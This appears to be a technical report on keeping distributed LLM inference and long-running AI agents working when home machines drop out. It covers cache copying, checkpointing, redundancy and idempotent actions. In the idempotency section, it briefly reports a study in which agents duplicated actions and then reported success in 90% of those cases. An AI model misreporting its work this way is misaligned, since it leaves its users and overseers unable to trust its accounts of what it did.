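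Another option is to keep an inactive copy on a machine that is doing other work, where it takes up memory but no computing time. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* describes a system that does this with parts of a model and activates a copy when the original becomes unavailable.

### How Petals moves layers between machines

Even if every replica does useful work, the stage with the fewest machines limits the whole system, because every token has to pass through every stage. If 60 usable machines are spread randomly over ten stages, the smallest stage has only about three on average. The system can then do only about half the work it could do with six machines at each stage.

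Petals lets servers choose their own layers. Each server announces which layers it holds and how many tokens per second it can process. A new server adds up the speeds of the servers holding each layer and looks for the slowest part of the model. Suppose six layers have total speeds of 50, 20, 30, 10, 40 and 60 tokens per second, and the new server can hold two consecutive layers. Layer 4 is the slowest, so the server takes it along with layer 3, which is slower than layer 5.

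Running servers also check regularly whether they should move. Each server simulates its own move and the moves other servers would make in response, and goes ahead only if the system's total speed would rise by at least 20%. A lower threshold would keep the layers better balanced, but each move discards the KV caches for the layers the server drops, which interrupts the requests using them.

Borzunov and colleagues compared this method with a search of all possible assignments and found that it usually reached 90% to 100% of the best possible speed. They also tested it on 206 simulated servers that could each hold one to ten of BLOOM's 70 layers. The number online rose and fell daily, between lows of 15–25 and peaks of 100–110.

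| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Servers pick layers at random | No complete chain most of the time |
| Servers choose well when they join, but never move | Reasonable speed while servers are joining, but a quick drop when they leave |
| Servers also move later | A complete chain throughout, usually within 10–15% of the best possible speed |

At the lowest points, the servers online had room for only about 1.2 to 2 copies of each layer on average, so moving layers between servers can replace many spare copies. But the simulated servers had no graphics cards and followed a smooth schedule, with no sudden loss of a whole internet provider. Real servers would also need minutes to download their new layers unless they already had them on disk.

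### Copying the cache all the time

Each eight-layer stage of the 70-billion-parameter Llama adds 33 KB to its cache for every token. At one token per second, sending a copy to another node takes 0.26 Mbit/s, about 1% of a 20 Mbit/s upload connection. A node working on many requests at once would fill that connection at a total of 76 tokens per second.

The cache for a long existing text is harder to copy. For a 50,000-token document, the cache for one stage is 1.6 GB, which takes 11 minutes to upload at 20 Mbit/s. If the original node leaves before then, the copy is incomplete. The second node also needs memory for the copy, which can leave too little for other requests. Jayakody and colleagues note that the cache can exceed 300 GB for long inputs, so keeping full copies can exhaust even a server's main memory.

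An early system of this kind came from Strati, Mcallister and colleagues (2024), in *DéjàVu*. Each node continuously sends its cache to the node that runs the next stage. If B fails in a chain of four nodes, A to D, recovery works as follows:

1. A controller notices that B has stopped sending regular signals and pauses the others.
2. C sends the copy of B's cache back to B.
3. A sends its own cache to B again, because B was holding A's spare copy.
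4. The controller finds the first token that C's copy doesn't cover, and the whole chain resumes from there.

Making spare copies slowed generation by no more than 2%. In a test with a 66-billion-parameter model, one failure near the end of a long answer increased the total time by 24% with copying and by 91% when the system restarted the request. In a longer run with three failures, copying reduced the total time by about 14%.

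These results depend on conditions that home computers don't meet. The machines had connections of 32 to 40 Gbit/s, at least 1,600 times as fast as a 20 Mbit/s upload. The method also assumes that the failed hardware soon returns, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReviveMoE*. C has a copy of B's cache but not B's weights, so it can't take over if B's owner has turned B off for the night. It would first have to send the cache to a third machine, and the transfer could take those 11 minutes.

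Qian and colleagues' KevlarFlow avoids this because it sends the copy to a node with the same layers. In their tests, with copies of the model in data centres across the United States, copying the cache increased the average time per request by 2.3% with eight nodes and 4.0% with sixteen. Each stage of their smaller model also produces about 33 KB of cache per token, so copying it takes as much bandwidth per token as copying from a stage in the ten-stage chain. These timings are the most encouraging result for home machines, although the tests used 1 Gbit/s links, which are 50 times as fast as a 20 Mbit/s upload. When memory runs short, KevlarFlow drops the copies and recomputes the cache if needed.

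*FailSafe* reports recovery 183 times faster with a cache backed up in advance, but this applies to processors inside a data-centre server.

### Copying on warning

Copying the cache only when a machine is about to leave uses no extra memory or bandwidth until then. Miao, Shi and colleagues (2023) built *SpotServe* for spot instances, which are cloud machines that providers rent out at up to 90% off but can take back at about 30 seconds' notice. SpotServe keeps generating during the notice period and stops just in time to move the cache. If moving the cache takes 10 seconds and each token takes half a second, SpotServe can generate almost 40 more tokens first.

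SpotServe then rearranges the remaining machines, possibly into a different number of stages. To limit data transfer, it places each machine where it can reuse the most weights and cache. Miao and colleagues replayed two 20-minute periods from a record of real spot instances, using models with up to 30 billion parameters. The slowest 1% of requests finished 2.4 to 9.1 times faster than with the alternatives, and costs were up to 54% lower than with ordinary cloud machines.

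If a machine leaves earlier than expected, SpotServe discards that machine's cache and has to recompute it. Home machines would normally leave this way, and even with 30 seconds' notice, a home connection could upload only a small part of a long cache.

*ShuntServe* (2026) notes that a model on one cloud machine could often finish its work within the notice period, but that a long request spread across several machines may not finish in time.

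### Rebuilding the cache instead

If there is no copy of the cache, the system can recompute it from the saved text. The text takes almost no storage, but the work of recomputing grows faster than the text does. *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving* (2026) explains that part of the computation grows quadratically, because each token has to draw on all the tokens before it. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, recomputing 250,000 tokens takes about 11 times as much computation as recomputing 50,000, while the cache is only five times as large. Copying therefore compares better with recomputing as the text gets longer.

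Bandwidth matters just as much. *An Internet for the KV Cache* (Ray, Feamster and Jiang, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose cache for 100,000 tokens is about 1 GB, down from 9 GB in DeepSeek-V3.2. Sending 1 GB over a 10 Gbit/s connection takes 0.8 seconds, while recomputing it on eight of NVIDIA's B200 processors takes about 15 seconds. At 20 Mbit/s, sending it would take almost seven minutes. Sending is faster than recomputing on those processors only above about 530 Mbit/s. Home graphics cards would recompute the cache much more slowly, so copying would be worthwhile on slower connections too.

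For small models on slow connections, moving the cache makes little sense. *Towards Distributed Inference of LLMs on a P2P Network* gives the example of a model with half a billion parameters, whose 42 MB cache for 3,000 tokens would take 17 seconds to send at 20 Mbit/s. Forwarding the request to the machine that already has the cache is much faster.

The table compares the options for one eight-layer stage and a 50,000-token text, with home machines that upload at 20 Mbit/s.

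| Method | Cost before a failure | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the cache continuously to a node with the same layers | 1.6 GB of traffic and 1.6 GB of memory | About 30 seconds to reconnect, if KevlarFlow is a guide |
| Copy the cache on warning | None | Works only with 11 minutes' notice |
| Recompute from the text | About 200 KB of storage | At least 5.5 minutes, and the earlier stages have to help |
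| Replay from the client's record | 0.8 GB of traffic and storage | At least 5.5 minutes |

Not everyone agrees that saving individual requests is worthwhile. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving* argues that a system that detects failures promptly should focus mainly on getting servers working again, not on preserving each request's progress. This makes sense for short requests in a data centre. It also fits a Microsoft study cited by Jayakody and colleagues, in which about 60% of serious incidents came from the inference software rather than the hardware. When only the software crashes, the weights can stay in the processor's memory. But a home computer that shuts down loses everything in memory, and losing a request's progress matters much more for an agent with a history of 250,000 tokens than for someone asking a short question.

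### Running every step twice

Two nodes can also run the same stage for the same request, and the next stage uses whichever result arrives first. This halves capacity, because 20 machines serve one chain instead of two.

The second node builds its own cache, so the first node doesn't have to send a copy. For the ten-stage Llama chain, this reduces traffic, because the second node receives 16 KB of activations per token instead of 33 KB of cache. With stages of fewer than four layers, copying the cache would use less bandwidth, because the cache would be smaller than the activations.

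Duplicate computation is particularly good at hiding slow nodes. Suppose each node has a 5% chance of pausing on any given token, perhaps because its owner is loading a web page. In a chain of ten single nodes, only 60% of tokens would avoid a pause. With two nodes per stage, a token waits only if both nodes in a pair pause at once, so 98% would avoid one.

It also makes interruptions much rarer. With average sessions of 4.62 hours, ten pairs of nodes lose one node every 14 minutes on average. If a replacement takes ten minutes to load the stage and rebuild its cache, the other node in the pair has a 3.5% chance of leaving during that time. The chain would then be interrupted about every six and a half hours, compared with every 28 minutes for ten single nodes. This assumes that departures are independent and that new machines are as reliable as old ones, so the real improvement would probably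 be smaller.

Miao and colleagues left redundant approaches out of their comparison because running several copies of a large model would cost too much. This objection is stronger for rented processors than for home machines that would otherwise be idle. The second node could also work more efficiently by collecting activations and processing them in groups, as in prefill. It would then be slightly behind when the first node left, but would have far less to process than a new replacement.

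### Coded computation

Coding can protect against slow or missing nodes with less than a full second copy. *General Coded Computing in a Probabilistic Straggler Regime* (2025) describes a system that mixes the inputs, has nodes compute on the mixtures, and works out the intended results from whichever nodes respond.

Suppose two nodes each multiply a different list of numbers by the same matrix, and a third multiplies the sum of the two lists by that matrix. If the second node disappears, subtracting the first node's result from the third's gives exactly the missing result. Three nodes are therefore enough to tolerate the loss of any one, whereas running each of the two original multiplications twice would take four.

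This works because matrix multiplication is linear, so the result for a sum is the sum of the results. A whole layer of a language model isn't linear, so the system could apply the code only to the matrix multiplications inside each layer. It would then have to combine results several times per layer, which would be as slow as tensor parallelism over home connections.

Moradi, Tahmasebi and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Learning-Theoretic Foundation for General Coded Computing*, propose a method that works for whole neural networks but recovers only approximate results. They tested it on networks with millions of parameters, so it isn't clear how well it would work on a model with 70 billion. An error in one stage of a language model would affect all later stages and stay in their caches for the rest of the answer.

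Coding isn't always faster, even where it gives exact results. *CoCoI* (2025), which analyses image-processing networks spread over several devices, proves that coding reduces the average delay when the random part of the devices' delays is at least as large as the fixed part. Home computers might well be that unpredictable, but the proof doesn't cover language models.

### Doing without some of the experts

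Many recent models can keep working with some weights missing. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many small networks called *experts*, and a gating function picks a few of them for each token. Data centres often spread the experts in each layer over many processors. If one processor fails, the gating function can pick the next-best experts on the remaining processors.

Li and colleagues measured how much losing experts harms DeepSeek-V3 by disabling some of them and running ten standard tests. In one version they disabled the experts the model used most for each test, and in the other they spread the losses evenly. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, is the only one of the ten tests that isn't multiple choice.

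| Experts lost | Average score, most-used experts lost | Average score, even losses | GSM8K, most-used experts lost | GSM8K, even losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 68.3% | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 1/32 | 68.1% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 63.5% |
| 1/16 | 67.5% | 67.8% | 61.6% | 63.7% |
| 1/8 | 66.3% | 66.8% | 54.0% | 58.9% |
| 1/4 | 62.5% | 64.1% | 31.8% | 53.4% |
| 1/2 | 54.2% | 63.1% | 11.1% | 52.3% |

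Losing 1/32 of the experts made almost no difference. Larger losses lowered GSM8K scores far more than the averages suggest, probably because the model has to write out several steps and one mistake can make the answer wrong. Agents also work in many steps, so GSM8K is probably a better guide for them than the averages.

*Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference* (2026) rejects running without some experts, even briefly, because the model is then incomplete. Its system first looks for the missing experts on processors that are still running, then copies them to where they are needed. Li and colleagues also prefer to use spare copies if there are any. With these, their system recovered from a failure in 10.2 seconds, compared with 83.1 seconds for a restart. When it had no spare copies of the missing experts, loading them from disk alone took about 40 seconds.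 They designed the system for one failed processor at a time.

Home machines would be missing far more often than this. If 32 machines with 60% availability each held 1/32 of the experts, about 40% of the experts would be missing at any moment. The system would still need replicas, but fewer than if every expert had to be present. With four copies of each expert, an average of 2.6% would be missing, less than 1/32. Having all the experts present at once 99% of the time would take nine copies of each.

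The main obstacle is network delay. In nearly every layer, activations have to travel to the chosen experts and the results have to travel back. DeepSeek-V3 has about 60 layers, so at 50 milliseconds per transfer, the delays alone would total about six seconds per token.

Training can tolerate such delays more easily because many pieces of text can be in progress at once. In *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts*, Ryabinin and Gusev (2020) proposed training models on volunteers' PCs. If an expert doesn't respond, their system leaves it out and gives the others more weight. Their small language model did slightly better when each expert failed to respond 10% of the time during training than when none failed. They think the failures stopped the model from fitting its limited training data too closely. A model trained with experts missing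 may cope better with losing them than DeepSeek-V3 did, but this experiment is too small to show that for a large model.

A system can also combine several complete models, so that each machine can do useful work alone. In *Mixture of Thoughts* (2025), a router picks three of seven models for each question, and the chosen models exchange information as they work. Removing one of the seven lowered accuracy by only 0.57 percentage points on average. But each model has to fit on its own machine, so home computers could combine small models this way but couldn't run a large one.

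## How does an agent's work survive an interruption?

Petals and similar systems repair a chain in the middle of one answer, but an agent needs many answers to finish a task. Each round of command and result is a *turn*, which the agent adds to its transcript. In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents working on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. A task took about 117 turns, and the median turn lasted 3.34 seconds. On a chain that produces one token per second, 117 turns of 200 tokens each would take six and a half hours.

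The agent's program runs on the client, which is a separate point of failure. The client also organises repairs to the chain, so spare copies of the stages don't help if the client disappears. If a home computer's sessions average 4.62 hours and its risk of leaving is constant, it has only about a 24% chance of lasting six and a half hours.

An interrupted agent has also changed things outside the model. It may have edited files, started programs or sent emails, and whatever resumes the task has to take those changes into account.

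### What there is to save

*Agent state* is everything an agent needs to continue a task, including its transcript, its files and the status of its actions. Some tasks also depend on programs the agent has started, such as a web server it is testing. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of state from which work can resume.

| Part of the state | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Transcript of 100,000 tokens, at four bytes per token | 400 KB |
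| An agent program's variables and 5,000 stored notes | 203 KB |
| Record of one action | 10 KB |
| Memory of running programs | 150 to 185 MB between actions, with peaks above 4 GB |
| KV cache for the transcript, 70-billion-parameter Llama | 33 GB |

The figure for saving and reloading the notes, less than 7 milliseconds, comes from *Turn* (2026), which describes a programming language for agents. The memory figures combine Wu and colleagues' numbers with a recording in *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) of a coding agent that still held about 150 MB after a command that had needed 469 MB.

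An agent's files vary too much in size to give a typical figure, but most of them stay the same from one turn to the next. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *DeltaBox* that one step of a software repair task changed about 0.005% of the file data and 12.2% of the program memory. A system that saves only the changes therefore has little to copy.

An agent system can save the transcript and recompute the KV cache by prefill, or save the cache and move it. The cache is about 80,000 times the size of the transcript. At 20 Mbit/s, the transcript uploads in 0.16 seconds, while the cache takes 22 minutes even if each node in the ten-stage chain uploads its own share at the same time. Prefill sends 1.6 GB of activations over each link, which takes about 11 minutes if all the links transfer at once. For this model, saving only the transcript therefore takes less storage and less time.

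For models with very small caches, however, uploading the cache is faster than sending the activations. The growing part of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's cache would take up about 89 MB for the same text and upload in 36 seconds, while its activations would take about 27 minutes per link.

If the agent's machine fails but the chain's nodes keep running, the nodes may still have their caches in memory. But in Petals, a server stops working on an answer when its connection to the client closes, so a new client would have to rebuild every cache.

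### Saving the conversation is rarely enough

Many agent frameworks save the conversation and their own record of progress but not the files or running programs. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) gives LangGraph and CrewAI as examples.

Wu and colleagues took 50 Terminal-Bench tasks that an agent had already solved, crashed each one at a random point and tried three ways of recovering. They ran one version of the test with the model's recorded responses from the original run and the other with a live model that could react to what it found.

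| What the system restored | Tasks solved, recorded responses | Tasks solved, live model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 6% | 28% |
| Conversation and files | 48% | 34% |
| Nothing, so the task started again | 100% | 100% |

Restarting always worked, but the median task took 1.81 times as long with recorded responses and 1.55 times as long with a live model. When only the conversation was restored, the live model sometimes noticed that files were missing and recreated them. When the files were restored too, the live model did worse than the recorded responses. The researchers explain that when an agent notices something missing, it may try to fix it and disturb its surroundings further.

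How much an agent's recovery depends on restoring its running programs varies by task. In a larger test on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software projects, restoring the conversation and files was enough every time. On Terminal-Bench, restoring only the conversation and files worked in 28% of runs with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and 42% with another agent, because later commands often relied on programs that were already running.

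Crab, which Wu and colleagues built, tracks what each turn changes and saves only that. With Claude Code, 87% of turns changed nothing that needed saving, 5% needed only the files saved, and 8% needed both the files and the program memory saved. Crab saves each checkpoint while the agent waits for the model's next response, so the agent usually loses no time. Half of the checkpoints took no more than 0.1 seconds, and 99% took no more than a second. Every run recovered correctly, and tasks with one crash took at most 1.9% longer than tasks with none.

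Other systems save and restore an agent's work at very different speeds. Dong and colleagues compared six of them on software repair tasks in which the agent often returned to an earlier point and tried something else.

| System | Average save | Average restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 0.011 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| E2B, a commercial service | 1.07 seconds | 0.42 seconds |
| CubeSandbox | 0.84 seconds | 0.64 seconds |
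| Standard Linux tools for saving programs and files | 0.57 seconds | 0.61 seconds |
| Incremental snapshots of a virtual machine | 0.65 seconds | 2.57 seconds |
| Copying the files and repeating every earlier command | 0.31 seconds | 14.2 seconds |

DeltaBox is fast partly because it keeps a frozen copy of the agent's program in memory, and that copy disappears with the machine. All six systems also restored the agent from local storage. Wu and colleagues did test moving agents to new machines, and saving and restoring together took a median of 0.71 seconds. But those machines shared storage that could transfer 500 MB per second, 200 times as fast as a 20 Mbit/s home upload. At that upload speed, 185 MB of program memory would take 74 seconds to send.

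Some systems make sure there is no program memory to save. *SPROUT* (2026) describes a system that runs each command to completion and forbids background programs, so everything that lasts between turns is on disk. Before shutting down an idle agent's workspace, TenonAgent, by Zhang and colleagues, checks that nothing essential exists only in a running program or an open connection. If the check fails, the workspace stays in memory.

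Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, saves checkpoints that contain the conversation and chosen folders but no running programs, according to UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing*. It saves only between turns, so a ten-minute command delays the next checkpoint until the command ends. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, uses Inspect's checkpoints for long tests. After a crash, a person must enter a command to resume the test and supply the passwords and access keys again, because the system doesn't store them (METR's *Checkpointing & resume*).

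### How often to save

An agent has to save its progress as it works. *Crash recovery*, an example from the Agno agent framework, notes that a power cut or forced stop leaves no time for cleanup, so only the last checkpoint survives. Saving more often takes more time but leaves less work to repeat after a failure.

A rule that Young published in 1974 balances the two costs. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a short derivation. Let C be the time a save takes, M the average time between failures and T the time between saves. In the average period between failures, the system saves M / T times, which costs CM / T. A failure is equally likely at any point between two saves, so it destroys T / 2 of work on average. Recovery then takes a further time R. Dividing the total by M gives the fraction of time lost:

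C / T + T / (2M) + R / M.

The last term doesn't depend on T. The sum of the other two is smallest where its derivative with respect to T is zero:

−C / T² + 1 / (2M) = 0, so T = √(2CM).

At this interval the first two terms are equal, so the system spends as much time saving as repeating lost work. The two terms add up to √(2C / M).

Suppose a save takes 5 seconds and sessions on the agent's machine average 4.62 hours, or 16,632 seconds. The best interval between saves is √(2 × 5 × 16,632), or about 410 seconds, and the overhead is about 2.5%.

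| Time between saves | Time spent saving | Work repeated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 8.3% | 0.2% | 8.5% |
| 410 seconds | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 10 minutes | 0.8% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| 1 hour | 0.1% | 10.8% | 11.0% |

The exact interval matters little as long as it is roughly right. METR's default of ten minutes would add almost the same overhead here as the optimum. METR advises choosing the longest interval that keeps the possible loss of work acceptable.

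Recovery takes more time than either. If rebuilding the caches takes 11 minutes after each failure, R / M is 3.9%, and saving more often can't reduce it.

Daly later refined the rule to include the recovery time. Rahman, Nguyen and colleagues (2016), in *Checkpointing to minimize completion time for Inter-dependent Parallel Processes on Volunteer Grids*, give the formula as

T = √(2C(M + R)) − C.

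With an 11-minute recovery, this gives 411 seconds. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) derives a version that subtracts the recovery time from M instead of adding it, which gives about 400 seconds. The difference is negligible here. It would matter if recovery took nearly as long as the average session, but according to *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013), such formulas are valid only when saving and recovery are both short compared with the time between failures.

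In Young's rule, C is how long saving a checkpoint delays the work, which can be less than the time the copy takes to finish. An agent that waits minutes for each response from a slow chain can upload a small checkpoint during the wait, so C may be close to zero. The transcript is small enough to save after every turn, so Young's rule is more useful for deciding how often to save large sets of files and program memory.

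The rule also requires knowing M, which is difficult with home computers. Ni and Harwood (2007), in *An Adaptive Checkpointing Scheme for Peer-to-Peer Based Volunteer Computing Work Flows*, propose estimating it during the job. Each machine records how long its neighbours stay, measures how long saving and downloading take, and shares its estimates with the others. In their simulation, sessions initially averaged two hours and the departure rate doubled over 20 hours. A job that saved every five minutes took three times as long as one that adjusted its interval.

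Apart from this doubling, the simulation assumed a constant risk of departure. In the largest SETI@home group, the risk falls the longer a machine stays online. For that group, if a save takes 5 seconds, Young's rule gives an interval between saves of about five and a half minutes after a machine's first hour online and 13 minutes after a full day.

Ni and Harwood also consider jobs in which every machine must return to the last checkpoint when one leaves. If this applied to the ten-stage chain, M would be 28 minutes instead of 4.62 hours, and the best checkpoint interval would be about 130 seconds, with almost 8% overhead. Repairing a lost stage while the others keep their caches avoids this, so the agent's checkpoints mainly need to protect against the loss of its own machine.

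Rahman and colleagues combined checkpoints with replicas in Volpex, a system for running connected programs on volunteers' computers. A server stores a checkpoint only if enough time has passed since the last one and the new one is further along, so a slow replica can't overwrite a faster one's progress. To simplify the calculation of the checkpoint interval, they assume that a failed program restarts only at the end of the current interval. Each failure then loses a whole interval of work instead of half, so the interval comes to roughly √(CM), or 288 seconds in the example.

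### When an action might happen twice

A checkpoint can restore an agent's files, but it can't undo actions outside the machine, such as sending an email. Suppose an agent emails a customer an invoice, and its machine loses power before the agent records the invoice as sent. The resumed agent finds no record of the invoice and may send another. If the agent instead records the invoice as sent before sending it, a crash between the two steps means the customer never gets one.

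Ordinary agent software often leaves the programmer to handle interruptions. According to *Safe to Resume?*, LangGraph resumes from the last checkpoint and reruns the steps after it, including calls to the model and to tools.

The usual remedy is to make actions *idempotent*, so that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is naturally idempotent, but charging a credit card isn't. For a charge, the agent can send an *idempotency key*, a label that identifies the request. If the payment service receives the same key again, it returns the first result without making another charge.

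Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested software that records each action before starting it, sends a key with it and, after a crash, checks with the receiving service whether the action took place. In each of 200 trials, Xu either crashed the software between an action and the record of its completion or delivered a request again. This software never repeated an action, while three simpler versions each did so in 117 of the trials.

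Xu then removed the step of checking with the service. The software still repeated nothing, but in all 100 crashes it couldn't determine whether the action had happened. Keys therefore prevent duplicates but don't show whether an action happened, and the agent needs that information to decide what to do next.

The complete version handled about 42 actions per second on Linux, compared with 319 for the simplest version, and stored about 10 KB more per action. On a Windows PC it handled only three per second. The slowdown would hardly matter for an agent that takes minutes over each turn. The stricter rules can also leave actions unresolved. When Xu made some of the record-keeping fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed that way, because the software doesn't mark an action as finished without its record. *Nexus* (2026) describes a system with a similar restriction. It reuses the results of completed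 actions but doesn't automatically repeat any whose outcome is uncertain.

After an interruption, a capable model can sometimes work out whether its action went through. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, gave nine models tasks such as billing customers and announcing software releases, and interfered with their requests. When an action succeeded but the confirmation got lost, the six strongest models almost always checked before trying again, and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of cases. When the request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and the same models duplicated the action in 56% of cases. When the network delivered a request twice without any error, the duplication rate was 74%.

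Waiting before checking helps only if the agent waits long enough. In one of Li's tests, requests arrived between 40 seconds and two hours late. Waiting an hour before checking led to exactly one action in 84% of cases and took an average of 50 minutes per task. Using keys, with software that attached them automatically, raised the share to 94% and cut the time to a minute and a half. Agents also tended not to notice their mistakes, and reported success in 90% of the cases in which they had duplicated something.

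These agents remembered their first attempt, but an agent that resumes from a checkpoint made before the attempt won't, so it has no reason to check for one. The rate after a crash is therefore probably higher than Li's 0.5%.

Services also don't keep keys forever. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a set of business tools that recognise a repeated key for 24 hours by default. If an agent could resume only when its own machine came back, some interruptions would last longer than that. If the distributions that Javadi and colleagues fitted are exponential, about 19% of unusable periods in the largest SETI@home group would last more than 24 hours.

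The agent's permissions may also change while it is offline. In *Permission to Retry*, Marla and Bhatnagar (2026) treat the saved state, the permission to act and the evidence that an action happened as separate checks. They ran 168 recovery scenarios on both LangGraph and Temporal, a system for long-running business processes, and the outcomes they checked were the same on both. Those outcomes depended on the agent's current permission, what the outside service guaranteed and what evidence of the action remained.

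### Why a resumed agent may act differently

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, favoring likelier ones, so an agent that resumes from a perfect checkpoint can write something different from what it wrote before the crash. When Li ran identical situations twice, the agent's first action after a timeout was the same in 82% of pairs. The results varied less than the steps did. In 96% of 868 repeated cases, either both runs produced a duplicate or neither did.

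Turning off the randomness wouldn't guarantee the same text either. A replacement node may have a different graphics card, which can round numbers slightly differently and change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

A different path is harmless if nothing the agent did after the checkpoint had a lasting effect. But suppose an agent adds a line to a file and crashes, and the system restores the new file with an older copy of the agent's program. The agent may add the line again, or take another approach that doesn't account for it. Crab prevents this by storing the model's responses. When the restored program repeats an old request, Crab uses the stored responses to bring the program up to date without repeating the actions. The model generates new responses only after the program's state matches the files.

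Randomness can also defeat idempotency keys. The tools in *Agent-First Tool API* calculate each key from selected details of the request. If those details include the text of an email and the resumed model words it differently, the key changes and the customer gets two emails. In Li's tests, the agent made up a new key for a delayed request in only two cases, and both led to a duplicate action. None of the retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate, so an agent needs to save the exact request and its key before sending the request.

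## How much throughput is left after churn?

Take a single request on the ten-stage chain, with 50,000 tokens of existing text. A new chain runs for about 28 minutes, or 1,663 seconds, before it loses a machine. Suppose the client then needs 10 seconds to notice and 66 seconds to resend the missing stage's inputs at 100 Mbit/s, and the replacement needs 30 seconds to recompute the KV cache. The chain stops for 106 seconds in all, so the share of time it loses is

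106 / (1,663 + 106) = 6%.

If the client can upload at only 20 Mbit/s, resending takes five and a half minutes and the loss rises to 18%. A chain that would otherwise generate one token per second averages 0.94 on the faster connection and 0.82 on the slower one.

Only some of these inputs come from measurements.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Average session | 4.62 hours | Measured on SETI@home computers, 2007–2009 |
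| Availability | 26% | Measured on the same computers |
| Record of one stage's inputs | 0.82 GB | Calculated from the model's dimensions |
| Connection speed | 100 or 20 Mbit/s | Assumed |
| Time to notice a loss | 10 seconds | Assumed |
| Time to recompute the cache | 30 seconds | Assumed, allowing for a card slower than the one that would need 20 |
| Replacement with the right weights | Ready at once | Assumed |
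| Departures | Independent, with constant risk | Assumed, though the data contradict it |

The last assumption causes errors in both directions. A chain that has run for days loses a node only about every two hours. At that rate, it loses 1.5% of its time on the faster connection and 5% on the slower one.

But on the campus that Jia and colleagues studied, sudden departures were up to six times as frequent in the busy hours, when the network was slowest. Suppose the ten-stage chain followed that pattern with the same average number of departures, and the network ran at 20 Mbit/s for four busy hours a day and 100 Mbit/s the rest of the time. The chain would lose about 42% of the busy hours and 3% of the remaining time, or 10% overall.

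### Little lost time, but a large pool

Recovery greatly shortens long jobs. A job that needs two hours of running time takes 35 hours on average if it restarts from zero after every loss. With recovery it takes 2 hours and 8 minutes, or 2 hours and 27 minutes on the slower connection.

However, this estimate assumes that a replacement is always ready. Keeping every stage of a ten-machine chain covered 99% of the time takes 230 enrolled machines, or 23 for each machine in the chain. Only about 60 of the 230 are usable at any moment, which accounts for a factor of almost four. The remaining factor of six comes from spares, since the chain uses only ten of those 60 at a time.

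If any machine could take over any stage, 68 machines would be enough. But if the replacement had to download its weights first, the chain would lose 42% of its time. Even if every machine already had the whole model on disk, the system would need almost seven enrolled machines for each working machine.

If the system can recover, churn slows a single stream only slightly, but it makes the required pool of machines many times larger. Someone running a large model on other people's computers will probably find it harder to get enough suitable machines than to tolerate the pauses.

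### When repairs take over

The loss is small only because repairs take much less time than the gaps between departures. The table changes one part of the example at a time. For shorter chains, it includes the extra time a replacement needs to recompute more layers.

| Version of the example | Average time to first loss | Time lost at 100 Mbit/s | Time lost at 20 Mbit/s | Machines enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
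| Original, with 50,000 tokens | 28 minutes | 6% | 18% | 230 |
| 10,000 tokens | 28 minutes | 2% | 5% | 230 |
| 250,000 tokens | 28 minutes | 29% | 54% | 230 |
| 4 stages of 20 layers | 69 minutes | 4% | 9% | 80 |
| 40 stages of 2 layers | 7 minutes | 17% | 45% | 1,120 |
| Sessions of 1.3 hours | 8 minutes | 18% | 44% | 230 |
| Sessions of 90 hours, 84% availability | 9 hours | 0.3% | 1% | 40 |

Long texts are the biggest problem for agents, whose transcripts keep growing. At 250,000 tokens and 20 Mbit/s, the chain spends more time on repairs than on generating text. A model with a smaller cache wouldn't help much with this method, because the client resends activations rather than the cache.

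Longer chains lose machines more often and need more of them. Going from ten stages to four cuts the required pool from 230 machines to 80. Four stages are enough on 24 GB graphics cards if the weights are compressed to 4 bits.

The 1.3-hour sessions match the upper limit for the ZeroAccess network with the most churn. Nobody measured that network's availability in the same way, so the pool size of 230 assumes the 26% availability from SETI@home. If infected PCs were available less often than that, the pool would have to be larger.

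### Many requests at once

A pool of 230 machines is very wasteful for one stream but much less wasteful for many. When a chain works on a single request, only one of its ten nodes is busy at a time, so the other nine can process different requests.

Borzunov and colleagues measured BLOOM's throughput on ten servers, each with an RTX 3090 gaming card. On a fast network, a single client got 1.65 tokens per second. When ten clients used the servers together, each got 1.17, so total throughput rose about sevenfold. On a slower network, with 100 Mbit/s connections and a 100-millisecond round trip, each of the ten clients got only 0.34.

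In the Llama example, a 24 GB card has room for one stage's weights and the caches of about five requests with 50,000 tokens each. The smallest stage has about three usable nodes, so the pool could serve around 15 such requests at once. That lowers the number of enrolled machines per stream to about 15.

However, one departure now interrupts five requests. If a single replacement receives their records one after another at 100 Mbit/s, the first request resumes after 106 seconds and the last after about six minutes. The average loss is then around 12% of running time instead of 6%. Sending the requests to different replacements would avoid the queue, but in a busy system those machines might not have enough spare memory.

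*Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* examined production systems for 18 weeks and found that most failures left the processor usable. A home PC that shuts down, however, loses all five caches.

### Network delay slows every token

Network delay can reduce throughput more than churn does, because it slows every token, while churn adds time only when a machine leaves. Borzunov and colleagues also ran BLOOM on 12 simulated servers of different sizes with 100 Mbit/s connections. Raising the round-trip delay from under 5 to 100 milliseconds cut the speed from 1.24 tokens per second to 0.57. This 54% loss occurred without any failures and was nine times the churn loss in the original ten-stage example.

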